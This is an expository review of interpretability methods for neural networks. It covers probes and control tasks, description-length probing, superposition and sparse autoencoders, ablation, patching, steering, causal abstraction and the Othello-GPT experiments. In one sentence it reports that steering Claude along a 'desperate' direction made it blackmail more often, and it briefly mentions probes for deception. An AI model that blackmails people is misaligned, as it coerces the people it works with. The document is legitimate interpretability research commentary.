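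In the agreement example, let V be the linear predictors that turn their total into a probability with the logistic (S-shaped) function. The usable information in a and b is then exactly zero, although a linear reader can be right 75% of the time. For any weights, the totals for the two correct sentences and the totals for the two faulty ones have the same sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so the average total is the same for both kinds of sentence. Moving a total away from zero in the wrong direction increases the loss more than moving one equally far in the right direction reduces it, so the best predictor gives every sentence a probability of one half. With m added to a and b, the usable information is 1 bit.

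So usable information can grow from layer to layer, while mutual information cannot. It also depends on which variable is being predicted from the other. Many encryption schemes rely on functions that are easy to compute and very hard to invert, so for a reader with limited computing power, the plain text gives much more usable information about the encrypted text than the encrypted text gives about the plain text. Usable information is also easier to estimate. Estimating mutual information between long vectors is notoriously difficult, but Xu and colleagues prove that, for a suitably limited V, the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) builds on the same definition and adds a version that measures the usable information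 a state provides beyond what another variable already provides.

Usable information depends on both the state and the set of readers, V, that might extract it. To ask whether an image classifier's third layer has usable information about cats, we have to specify V. The relevant readers seem to be the network's own later layers, but researchers rarely know what those layers can extract, so they choose a convenient V and hope it is a close approximation.

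Information can be easy to read without being useful. Baker and colleagues imagine a rat whose brain holds information about the texture of a maze's walls in a form that a linear reader could pick up at once. This information doesn't help the rat find food unless the rat wants to climb out.

### What a probe's score shows

Researchers measure usable information with probes. They record a layer's states over a set of labelled inputs, train a probe to predict the labels from some of the recorded states, and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the state's values for each label and turns the sums into probabilities. A probe with one or more hidden layers can also read a property encoded in other formats, such as the exclusive-or of two values in the state.

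Pimentel and colleagues show that the entropy of a property, minus a probe's average loss in bits, is never more than the mutual information between the property and the state. A probe's score on new examples can therefore underestimate the information a state carries about the property but, apart from sampling error, cannot overestimate it.

A poor score establishes less than a good one, because the probe may just be of the wrong kind, as a linear probe is for agreement errors in the example above. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers commonly take a poor score to mean that the property is missing. *DirectProbe* (2021) adds that the score also depends on how the probe is trained and on its starting weights, and proposes measuring directly how far apart states with different labels are.

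Even when a probe scores well, the information might be present in a form so awkward that the probe does most of the computation needed to extract it. This was the main dispute about probes between 2019 and 2021. The experiments used networks that are now small and old, but the arguments apply unchanged to current ones.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For comparison they devised a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a tag at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Cabinet" might always count as a preposition. No amount of grammar in the states helps with this, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

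| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe is hardly better than the linear one at finding parts of speech but much better at memorising meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo has put parts of speech into a convenient form. But on the harder task of finding which word each word depends on, the simplest probe scored 89.0% and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, which suggests that some of the syntax is in a form the simplest probe misses.

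Pimentel and colleagues reject the reasoning behind this. If a probe is meant to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the one that predicts best, whatever its size, because it gives the tightest estimate. On this view, researchers don't have to choose between saying that the state encodes the property and saying that the probe has learned the task. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language. They also object that a control task removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. In English, "blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love", but a control task gives it the same tag in both.

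The assumption that random tags can't be in the states is also questionable, because each tag depends only on the word, and the states carry information about which word they stand for. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption after a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, even though other tests had found the probe highly selective.

As they had recommended, Pimentel and colleagues trained the strongest probes they could on a multilingual BERT in eleven languages. As a baseline they used fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the entropy of the parts of speech was 3.61 bits. About 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained given BERT's states and 0.39 given fastText's vectors, so context contributed 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than the baseline. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's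 advantage was largest in English, at about 12% of the total entropy.

The true gain cannot be negative, since BERT's states also identify the word. The negative results arose because the probes had limited data, and because even the strongest probe extracts information more easily from some formats than others. A perfect probe would show how much context matters in English or Turkish but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues therefore rightly conclude that probing should measure how easily the information can be extracted, rather than mutual information.

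Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a property can be read from a network's states by the number of bits needed to send its labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the true label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message length must account for it too. Alice can send the probe's weights. Alternatively, she can send the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, after which both sides train the same probe on them and she uses it to send the next portion. They retrain the probe after each portion until Bob has all the labels. If the pattern is simple, the probe becomes accurate early and the rest of the message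 is short.

On ELMo's first layer, a large probe was 97.5% accurate on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags. Sending the real tags took 85,000 bits by the first method and 96,000 by the second, while sending the random tags took 470,000 and 515,000. The accuracies were similar, but by this measure the random tags took more than five times as much effort to extract. Voita and Titov report that the message lengths, unlike accuracies, stayed stable across ten probes of different sizes and shapes. The sender and receiver must still agree on a kind of probe beforehand, so the measure, like usable information, depends on the reader.

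Another control replaces the network instead of the labels. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through layers with random, untrained weights. A linear probe on the result identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer, so the high accuracy has little to do with training. Random weights mix the numbers in a vector without destroying much information, and most English words have a usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word already does well. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the trained one. Words were harder to identify from the trained layer, and Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe's success there depended more on something the layer had learned.

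Current work still uses these controls, adapted to the shortcuts available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run ("patching") will succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves how often patching succeeds there. Probes are scored by the probability that they rank a successful state above a failed one, where chance is 0.5. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must be using information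 besides position.

Controls with random labels test for memorisation, but they don't show which property a probe is reading. A probe can pass them by reading a different property that happens to accompany the target in the data. Kumar's deception probes, which seemed to detect the instruction to lie, would very likely have passed. Only data in which the two properties don't always occur together can expose this problem. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that a state genuinely encodes the target property.

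### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what a researcher has thought to label. A more ambitious approach is to find a state's natural units, called features, and then work out what each one represents. Bereska and Gavves define a feature as a unit that does not break down further into simpler, independent factors. By that definition, the individual neurons in the invented layer from the beginning of this report are not features. The first neuron's activation is half the sum of two quantities that vary independently, one that depends on the noun's number and one that depends on whether the noun is "key" or "dog". The two diagonals are better candidates. Features in this sense need not match any human concept. Bereska and Gavves mention that changes to a picture too small for people to see may alter a network's answer because the network relies on patterns that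 mean nothing to us.

If a layer has n neurons, it has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, however, and the superposition hypothesis is that networks take advantage of this. Two neurons and three features are enough to show how it works. Let the features have the directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

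which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. If only the first feature is active, the state is (1, 0). A reader that measures the state along the three directions gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and if it replaces negative numbers with zero, it recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly. If the first two features are active together, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and the same reader gets (0.5, 0.5, 0), so it underestimates both. If all three are active, the state is (0, 0), as it would be if none were.

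Superposition is therefore a worthwhile trade-off when features are rarely active at the same time. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model that learns to use it. The model compresses a list of features x into a shorter state h = Wx, then reconstructs the list as max(0, Wᵀh + b). Training adjusts W and b to reduce the reconstruction errors, weighted by each feature's importance. In their illustration, which has five features and two neurons, the model represents more of the features as they become sparser.

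Superposition can also explain why single neurons so often respond to unrelated things, but there are other possible explanations. The features may be at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual neurons, as in the invented layer, or noise during training may have spread one feature over several neurons.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It computes a long list of feature activations f from the state and rebuilds the state from them:

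f = max(0, Ah + b), ĥ = Df + c.

Training adjusts A, D, b and c to make ĥ close to h while keeping the total activation in f small. The columns of D are the features' directions. The features come without labels, so people or other models have to work out what each one stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it.

The penalty on activation can determine which list of features the autoencoder returns for a state. In the example with three directions, d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, so the lists (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) yield the same state, and the penalty favours the first. The decomposition therefore depends on the researchers' assumption that few features are active at a time, as well as on the state. If that assumption is false of the network, the autoencoder will still return a short list. It would be sensible to treat its features like a probe's score, and to train the same autoencoder on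 an untrained copy of the network to see how many of the resulting features look just as meaningful.

Finding a feature doesn't establish what it does in the model. Some of the features active on plural nouns in Pythia-70M had no effect on the model's choice of verb. The features from Claude 3 Sonnet likewise show only what this kind of reader can extract from the model's states.

### Is linear readability the mark of representation?

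The toy model and the autoencoder both build a state by adding directions, each multiplied by a feature's strength. The linear representation hypothesis is that features in networks do correspond to directions, and that a state is approximately a sum of the active features' directions. In practice, many researchers go further and count a property as represented when a linear probe can read it.

One reason for this is that a layer begins by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding up the results, so anything a linear probe can read is available to a single neuron in the next layer. Baker and colleagues report that neuroscientists similarly call information "explicit" when one plausible further step of processing would give access to it.

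At the end of a language model the argument is almost a proof. The model scores each possible next word by multiplying the final vector h (after a rescaling step) by a vector for that word. It therefore prefers "are" to "is" exactly when

(u_are − u_is) · h > 0,

apart from any fixed constants. This is a linear reader. So if the model gets the verb right in 95% of sentences, a linear reader can tell plural from singular subjects in at least 95% of the same sentences. The argument applies only to the last layer, though, and only to properties that decide between words.

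Linear probes also have practical advantages. They need less data than more complex probes, and Hewitt and Liang found them the most selective. Steering experiments also give the hypothesis some support. Steering Claude along the "desperate" direction made it blackmail much more often, as one would expect if the model uses that direction as a unit.

However, linear readability leaves out some information that the network can easily use, because the next layer's neurons also apply a non-linear step. The agreement example needed just one such neuron. If a network keeps the number of the subject and the number of the verb in separate units, it can use the information about agreement errors almost immediately, although a linear probe would find none. Baker and colleagues make the same point about brains, where even single neurons can perform non-linear computations. Codes that run around a circle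 or along a curve are another difficulty for this criterion, because no single direction captures them.

The criterion is also too permissive. A biological neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, so a probe with access to the whole population may read information that never reaches a neuron that could use it. Similarly, each attention head in a transformer projects the state onto a much smaller set of directions, so it can't pick up a property that lies entirely along other directions.

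Long vectors also make linear reading easy. A linear reader of 768 numbers can fit any yes/no labelling of 769 states, however arbitrary, unless the states happen to be specially arranged. Testing the probe on new examples guards against this, but an untrained layer can still make a property linearly readable on new examples. If we feed the two units of the agreement example into a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and constants, a linear reader of that layer will almost certainly detect agreement errors.

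For these reasons, it seems best to treat linear readability as good evidence that a property is available to the next step of processing, particularly when controls have ruled out memorisation and the untrained network does worse. Linear readability is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation. Separating properties cleanly may not even help the network. Baker and colleagues cite a study in which networks whose states separated the factors in the data more cleanly were not necessarily better at handling new combinations of those factors.

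The fact that information is available to a network's next step doesn't show that the step uses it. For example, researchers have trained probes to read the positions of the pieces from the states of Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. The probes would be just as accurate if the network never used those positions.

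## Whether the network uses the information

Suppose that a network's last hidden layer has two neurons. The first has the activation z, which is 1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and 0 if it is singular. The second has the activation n, which is 1 if the last noun before the verb is plural and 0 if it is singular. The output weights are (0, 1), so the output is

0 × z + 1 × n = n,

and the network picks "are" if the output is above 0.5 and "is" if it isn't. A probe can read the subject's number from z without error, but we could set z to 0, 1 or 1,000 and the verb would stay the same. The network's mistakes would be rare, too, since the last noun before the verb is usually the subject. It goes wrong on phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet".

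Deleting a state may not show whether a network uses it. Suppose that another network stores the subject's number twice, as z₁ and z₂, and chooses the verb from these alone, picking "are" if z₁ + z₂ is above 0.5. For a plural subject both copies equal 1, so the sum is 2. Deleting either copy lowers the sum to 1, and the verb doesn't change. Deleting both copies does change the verb, and so does changing z₁ alone from 0 to 1 when the subject is singular. Whether an experiment finds that this network uses z₁ therefore depends on what value the researcher gives z₁ and which other states they leave unchanged.

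### Ways of intervening

Every intervention alters a state in the middle of a run and lets the network compute the rest as usual. Ablation replaces all or part of the state with a fixed value, usually zero or the average over many inputs. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives later layers a value they never received in training. The average can also be a state that no real input produces. In the invented layer from the beginning of this report, the states for "keys", "key", "dogs" and "dog" are (3, −1), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−3, 1), and their average is (0, 0), which none of the four nouns produces.

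Ablating a whole state also removes everything the state carries. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead erase one property and measure how the model's behaviour changes. A common way to erase a property is to find the direction w, of length 1, along which a linear probe reads it, and to subtract the part of the state that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

In the invented layer, number lies along the diagonal through (1, 1). Erasing it turns both "keys" and "key" into (2, −2), and both "dogs" and "dog" into (−2, 2). Later layers can still distinguish keys from dogs but not plurals from singulars. In a long vector, a new probe may find the property along another direction, so the researcher repeats the erasure until linear probes do no better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech and other linguistic properties from BERT's states before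 the word-prediction layer. They found that high probing accuracy does not mean the model uses the property to predict words.

Linear erasure does not remove information that is encoded non-linearly. In the earlier example of agreement errors, it would erase nothing, and the next layer could still detect the errors. Erasing many directions can also damage the state in general, so it is sensible to compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

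Patching replaces a state with one from another run. We run the model on "The keys to the cabinet", record the state at "cabinet" in some layer, then run it on "The key to the cabinet" and insert the recorded state at the same place. If the model now prefers "are", something in that state affects the verb. It could be the subject's number, or it could be the identity of the word "keys". Patching along a single direction v narrows this down. With v of length 1, and with b for the base run (the one we alter) and s for the source run, the new state is

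h′ = h_b + (v · (h_s − h_b))v.

Suppose the base is "dog", the source is "keys", and v is the number direction. The two states differ by (6, −2), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2). Adding that part to the state for "dog", (−3, 1), gives (−1, 3), which is the state for "dogs", so the patch has changed only the number.

Steering needs no source run, because the researcher adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the state, h′ = h + αv, whatever the input. Adding (2, 2) to the state for "dog" again gives the state for "dogs", but adding (2, 2) to the state for "dogs" gives (1, 5), which none of the four nouns produces. The network's response to such a state may tell us little about how it normally behaves.

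### Matching a network to an algorithm

These methods test one state at a time. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing a larger claim, that the network carries out a particular algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that shows how it works. The input consists of four items, and the correct answer is

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄),

that is, "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this first computes L, whether the left pair matches, and R, whether the right pair matches, and then compares L with R.

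On the base input (A, A, B, C), L is true and R is false, so the answer is "false". On the source input (D, E, F, F), L is false and R is true, so the answer is also "false". If the algorithm runs on the base input but L is given its value from the source input, L and R are both false and the answer is "true". If some part of the network's state plays the role of L, transferring that part from the source run to the base run should also make the network answer "true". This transfer is called an interchange intervention. The test is demanding because neither run gives "true" by itself, so the transfer can't succeed by copying the source run's answer.

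To state the condition in general, let V be a variable in the algorithm A, and let φ be an invertible map that rewrites the network's state as a new list of numbers, some of which the researcher assigns to V. Write A(b, V ← s) for the algorithm's output on the base input b when V has the value that it would have on the source input s. Write N(b, φ_V ← s) for the network's output when we rewrite its state with φ, replace the numbers assigned to V with those from the run on s, undo φ and continue. The network matches the algorithm if

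N(b, φ_V ← s) = A(b, V ← s)

for all inputs b and s, and also when we set several variables at once from different sources. The proportion of cases in which the two sides agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Stricter definitions also require that every state of the algorithm correspond to some state of the network, and that the match hold for any intervention, including values that no input would produce.

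Researchers rarely know φ in advance. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, trains φ by gradient descent until the network's outputs after interchange match the algorithm's. In the original version, φ can only rotate or reflect the state, so each variable corresponds to a set of directions.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. The players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs all over the board.

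In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves such as "D3, E3". Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and it never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. A version trained on only about 140,000 championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues also trained a model without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

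They then trained probes to read from the states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, only slightly fewer than the 26.7% they misclassified on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

The next step was to edit the board. Li and colleagues picked a square, say one with a white disc, and changed the state x in small steps so that the non-linear probe would report a black disc there:

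x′ = x − α ∂Loss/∂x,

where the loss measures how far the probe's report is from the desired board. This is how one trains a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the state changes. A single edit was not enough. In one example, probes showed the old colour again one layer later, because the later layer also drew on unedited states from earlier moves. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth to the last.

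If the network uses the board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Li and colleagues took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves after the edit, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Half of their 2,000 test cases were boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have learned what to predict there by memorising games.

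Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that the code was linear after all. Their probes predicted whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, but it never exceeded 75% with black and white, the labels the first researchers had used with their linear probes. The reason is the same as for agreement errors in the previous section. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move, and no linear probe can compute that from one unit for whose disc it is and another for whose turn it is.

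Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board by adding a direction to the states, without any gradient descent. Both teams' results, as average errors per case, were:

| Edit | Without the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards (gradient descent) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards (gradient descent) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour (adding a direction) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
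| Remove a disc (adding a direction) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit the board after move 30 (adding a direction) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

This is unusually good evidence that the network uses the information. Both teams chose their edits with probes trained to identify the board state, not to change the network's moves, and the rules of Othello determined in advance which moves should follow. Edits chosen this way would be unlikely to produce the right set of moves on thousands of boards if they worked through some part of the network unrelated to the board.

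The network may not always work out the board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's own predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were often all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes read the board correctly. This remained true when they required only 90% of the board, or only the discs that make each move legal. Late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a shortcut. But the edits after move 30 still worked, which suggests that the network uses both a shortcut and the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as updating the board and then picking legal moves, which seems too simple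 for the later part of the game.

Other recent work has mostly extended the original finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned similar features, which the researchers matched to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled examples. They call this considerably stronger evidence that the models learn the board. The result strengthens the evidence that different networks arrive at similar states, but it doesn't show that the models use those states, which the edits addressed. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) objects to treating the board as a set of separate probes. Squares and colours are distinct concepts, and the study looks for structure that the directions for different squares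 share. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that calling a state a board also relies on conventions that the network was never given, such as the one that assigns the token "D3" to a particular place on an 8 by 8 grid.

### Directions that are easy to read and do nothing

Othello-GPT's board directions can be used both to read the board state and to edit it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports that this is not usually true of directions found by probes. The study covers six Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in training from step 1,000 to step 143,000. It uses four families of tasks, including one where the prompt contains distracting cues and another where the right answer conflicts with what the model would otherwise predict. For each of the 192 combinations of model, training step and task family, Xun trained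 a linear probe to read a target variable from the residual stream. He then scaled the probe's direction to length 1, added it to the state, and measured how much the right answer's score rose relative to its strongest rival. He used random directions of the same length as a baseline.

In every model the probes were almost perfect from step 1,000 onwards, with at least a 0.99 probability of ranking a positive case above a negative one. The models' own answer scores took much longer to become informative, and on the same measure the largest model's rose from 0.524, near chance, to 0.909 at the end of training. Steering hardly worked. With the tasks combined, its effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random directions in 43 of the 48 pairs of model and training step. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering towards the right answer made it less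 likely. The one positive result, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

Xun also measured how much the states vary along the probe's direction. In the largest model, this variation grew 57-fold during training, but the effect of pushing the states along that direction stayed tiny. Xun attributes this to the network encoding the variable more and more strongly in its states while the output layers depend on it less and less in relative terms.

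According to the study's subtitle, internal representations become readable before they become causal. But steering never worked reliably in any model, so the results show that the states are readable, but not what happens to them later. The claim about order rests on 11 combinations that fit a particular developmental pattern. The largest effect anywhere was 0.016, and an effect of that size would have gone unnoticed in the two largest models, where the noise level was about 0.03. Tests of Xun's two preregistered hypotheses, about how the onset shifts with size and training, were inconclusive. A replication with two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

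Another reason for caution is that the best direction for reading a property may not be a good direction for changing it. Suppose a layer's state is (z + m, m), where m is unrelated to z. A probe with direction (1, −1) reads z exactly by subtracting the second number from the first. Suppose also that the next neuron adds the two numbers and gets z + 2m, which rises by 1 whenever z does. Pushing the state by (1, −1) leaves this sum unchanged, so a researcher who steered along the probe's direction would wrongly conclude that the network ignores z. Pushing by (1, 0) would have raised the sum by 1. Xun presents the experiment as a test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for writing. It is informative about that question, but it does not establish that the models ignore the variable.

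Subtracting the average state for z = 0 from the average state for z = 1 gives the direction (1, 0), as long as m is the same on average in both groups. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used this method on six models that take both images and text. For each concept, they took 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the differences between the states at the last token. They then added this average to the states for other inputs, one layer at a time, and checked whether the model's text mentioned the concept. At the best layer, averaged over the six models, the text mentioned the concept in 75% of cases for emotions, 59% for objects such as cats and apples, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice.

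The successes for objects came from a few layers, while those for abstract concepts were spread more evenly across layers. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models store knowledge of objects locally and knowledge of abstract concepts throughout the network. The data also fit another explanation. Pictures that illustrate justice have little in common, so the average difference between images with and without it may be a poor vector for whatever the model computes. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of linear codes may not suit highly abstract concepts.

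They also subtracted the vectors while the models were processing a picture of the object. The models then mentioned the object much less often, particularly after edits in the deeper layers. Unlike the results of adding a vector, this is evidence that the normal output depends on the state. But the internal score for the object's name rose steeply at the same time. Deng and colleagues think that the models compensate by relying more on the image, though they inferred this from the interventions rather than observing it. The subtraction may also have produced states so unusual that the scores no longer mean much.

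### Edits that open an idle pathway

An edit that changes the output in the expected way can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden neurons. For an input x, their activations are (x, 0, x). Let the output weights be (0, 2, 1), so the output is

0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x.

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output. We can patch from the input 5 into a run on the input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The two states, (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

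The patch makes the network behave exactly as if its input had been 5, but it doesn't change the only working neuron. Instead, it uses the variation in the first neuron to activate the second, which is inactive on every real input. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores x along this direction and uses it from there.

Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the causally disconnected part of the direction and repeating the patch. In this example, only the second neuron remains in the direction. Its activation is 0 in both runs, so the new patch has no effect, which exposes the illusion. Another test is to patch the whole state at that site. Replacing the first two neurons together gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

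*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) applies the second test to results that Makelov and colleagues obtained on indirect object identification. In this task, a language model has to continue a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Patching along one misleading direction reduced the difference between the two names' scores by 46.7%, while patching the whole output of the same component increased it by 8%. But the direction that Makelov and colleagues regarded as genuine also had a larger effect than the corresponding whole-state patch, so the comparison doesn't always distinguish misleading directions from genuine ones.

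Wu and colleagues replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. A whole-state patch might hide a real effect. Suppose that two neurons both have the activation x and that the next layer subtracts one from the other. Patching both changes nothing, although each of them affects the result on every run. The sign of the illusion is therefore that its second neuron never varies on real inputs, since a weak effect from the whole patch is not enough by itself.

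The example is also relevant to the wider worry that interventions push states outside their normal range. *Whose Effect Is It?* distinguishes harmless departures, which do not change behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. Limiting the size of the edit does not prevent pernicious departures. A patch along a single direction is never longer than the difference between two real states, yet the patch in the example still activated an idle neuron.

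Large edits can make a model behave abnormally. Deng and colleagues found that adding five times the normal vector in the last layers disrupted the text so badly that the model often failed to name the concept, although its scores favoured the concept more than ever. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which researchers held at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is a causal lever that the system actively exploits. The experiment supports the claim that the feature is a causal lever. Showing that the model exploits it would also require evidence from the feature's normal range, such as whether the model does worse on questions about the bridge when the feature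 is off.

### When the map does the work

The remaining objection applies to causal abstraction, which allows φ to be any invertible map. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ is unrestricted, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it, under fairly weak conditions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. In every layer, different inputs must produce different states, and every output must be obtainable from some state. The network must also have enough neurons, suitably ordered, to assign some to each variable in the algorithm.

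An interchange intervention combines numbers from several runs, and the algorithm determines the correct output for each combination. The proof assumes that some state in the layer produces that output, so we can choose φ so that its inverse maps each combination to such a state. Since every input has its own state, φ can work like a lookup table with a separate entry for every case. The network provides states that lead to the various outputs, but φ, which the researcher has chosen, carries out the algorithm.

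Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used a small three-layer network on the task with two pairs of items. With linear maps, interchange accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer keeps L and R there, but the fall disappeared with non-linear maps. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights.

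Researchers tested whether Pythia models performing indirect object identification contain a variable for whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. The models with 31 and 70 million weights can't do the task, but non-linear maps still matched them to an algorithm that uses this variable. The match was perfect for untrained models of every size. The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, yet a complex map matched it to the algorithm with nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. Because even untrained networks can match the algorithm perfectly, a perfect match is not evidence that a trained network carries it out.

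Even a good match between a network and an algorithm leaves other algorithms possible. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, regard alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, and cite earlier work showing that one circuit can fit many algorithms and one algorithm can fit many circuits. They propose testing whether two models work in the same way without specifying how either works. They vary the parts of each model that don't matter for the task and check whether the variants' states resemble the other model's states as closely as those of their own model. For indirect object identification, agreement was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family but 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. This method avoids choosing an algorithm, but it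 compares states linearly, so it still requires a decision about which maps to allow.

### Which maps to allow

Most researchers allow only linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues' own results offer some support for this. In the model that learned to identify indirect objects during training, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas complex maps did equally well before and after it learned the task. They say that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis but that they can't justify the intuition formally. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even they can learn part of the task.

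The argument for linear maps is the same as the argument for linear probes and has the same weaknesses. Othello-GPT also shows that a linear map can fail only because the researcher picked the wrong variable. If Li and colleagues had stopped when their linear probes for black and white failed, they would have missed a representation of the board that the network was using.

Another proposal is to allow complex maps but penalise complexity, as Voita and Titov do for probes by counting the bits needed to send the labels. This discourages lookup tables but leaves open how large the penalty should be. Sutter and colleagues consider generalisation more important. When they trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it failed, as a lookup table would. However, the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, even for untrained networks.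 Success on new examples is therefore more convincing the more those examples differ from the training examples.

If the claim is that later layers use a variable, the most principled restriction would be to require the map φ to extract it in a way that those layers can. For example, a map that relies on directions an attention head doesn't read can't describe what that head uses. Applying this restriction requires knowing a good deal about the later layers, which is often what the researcher is trying to find out.

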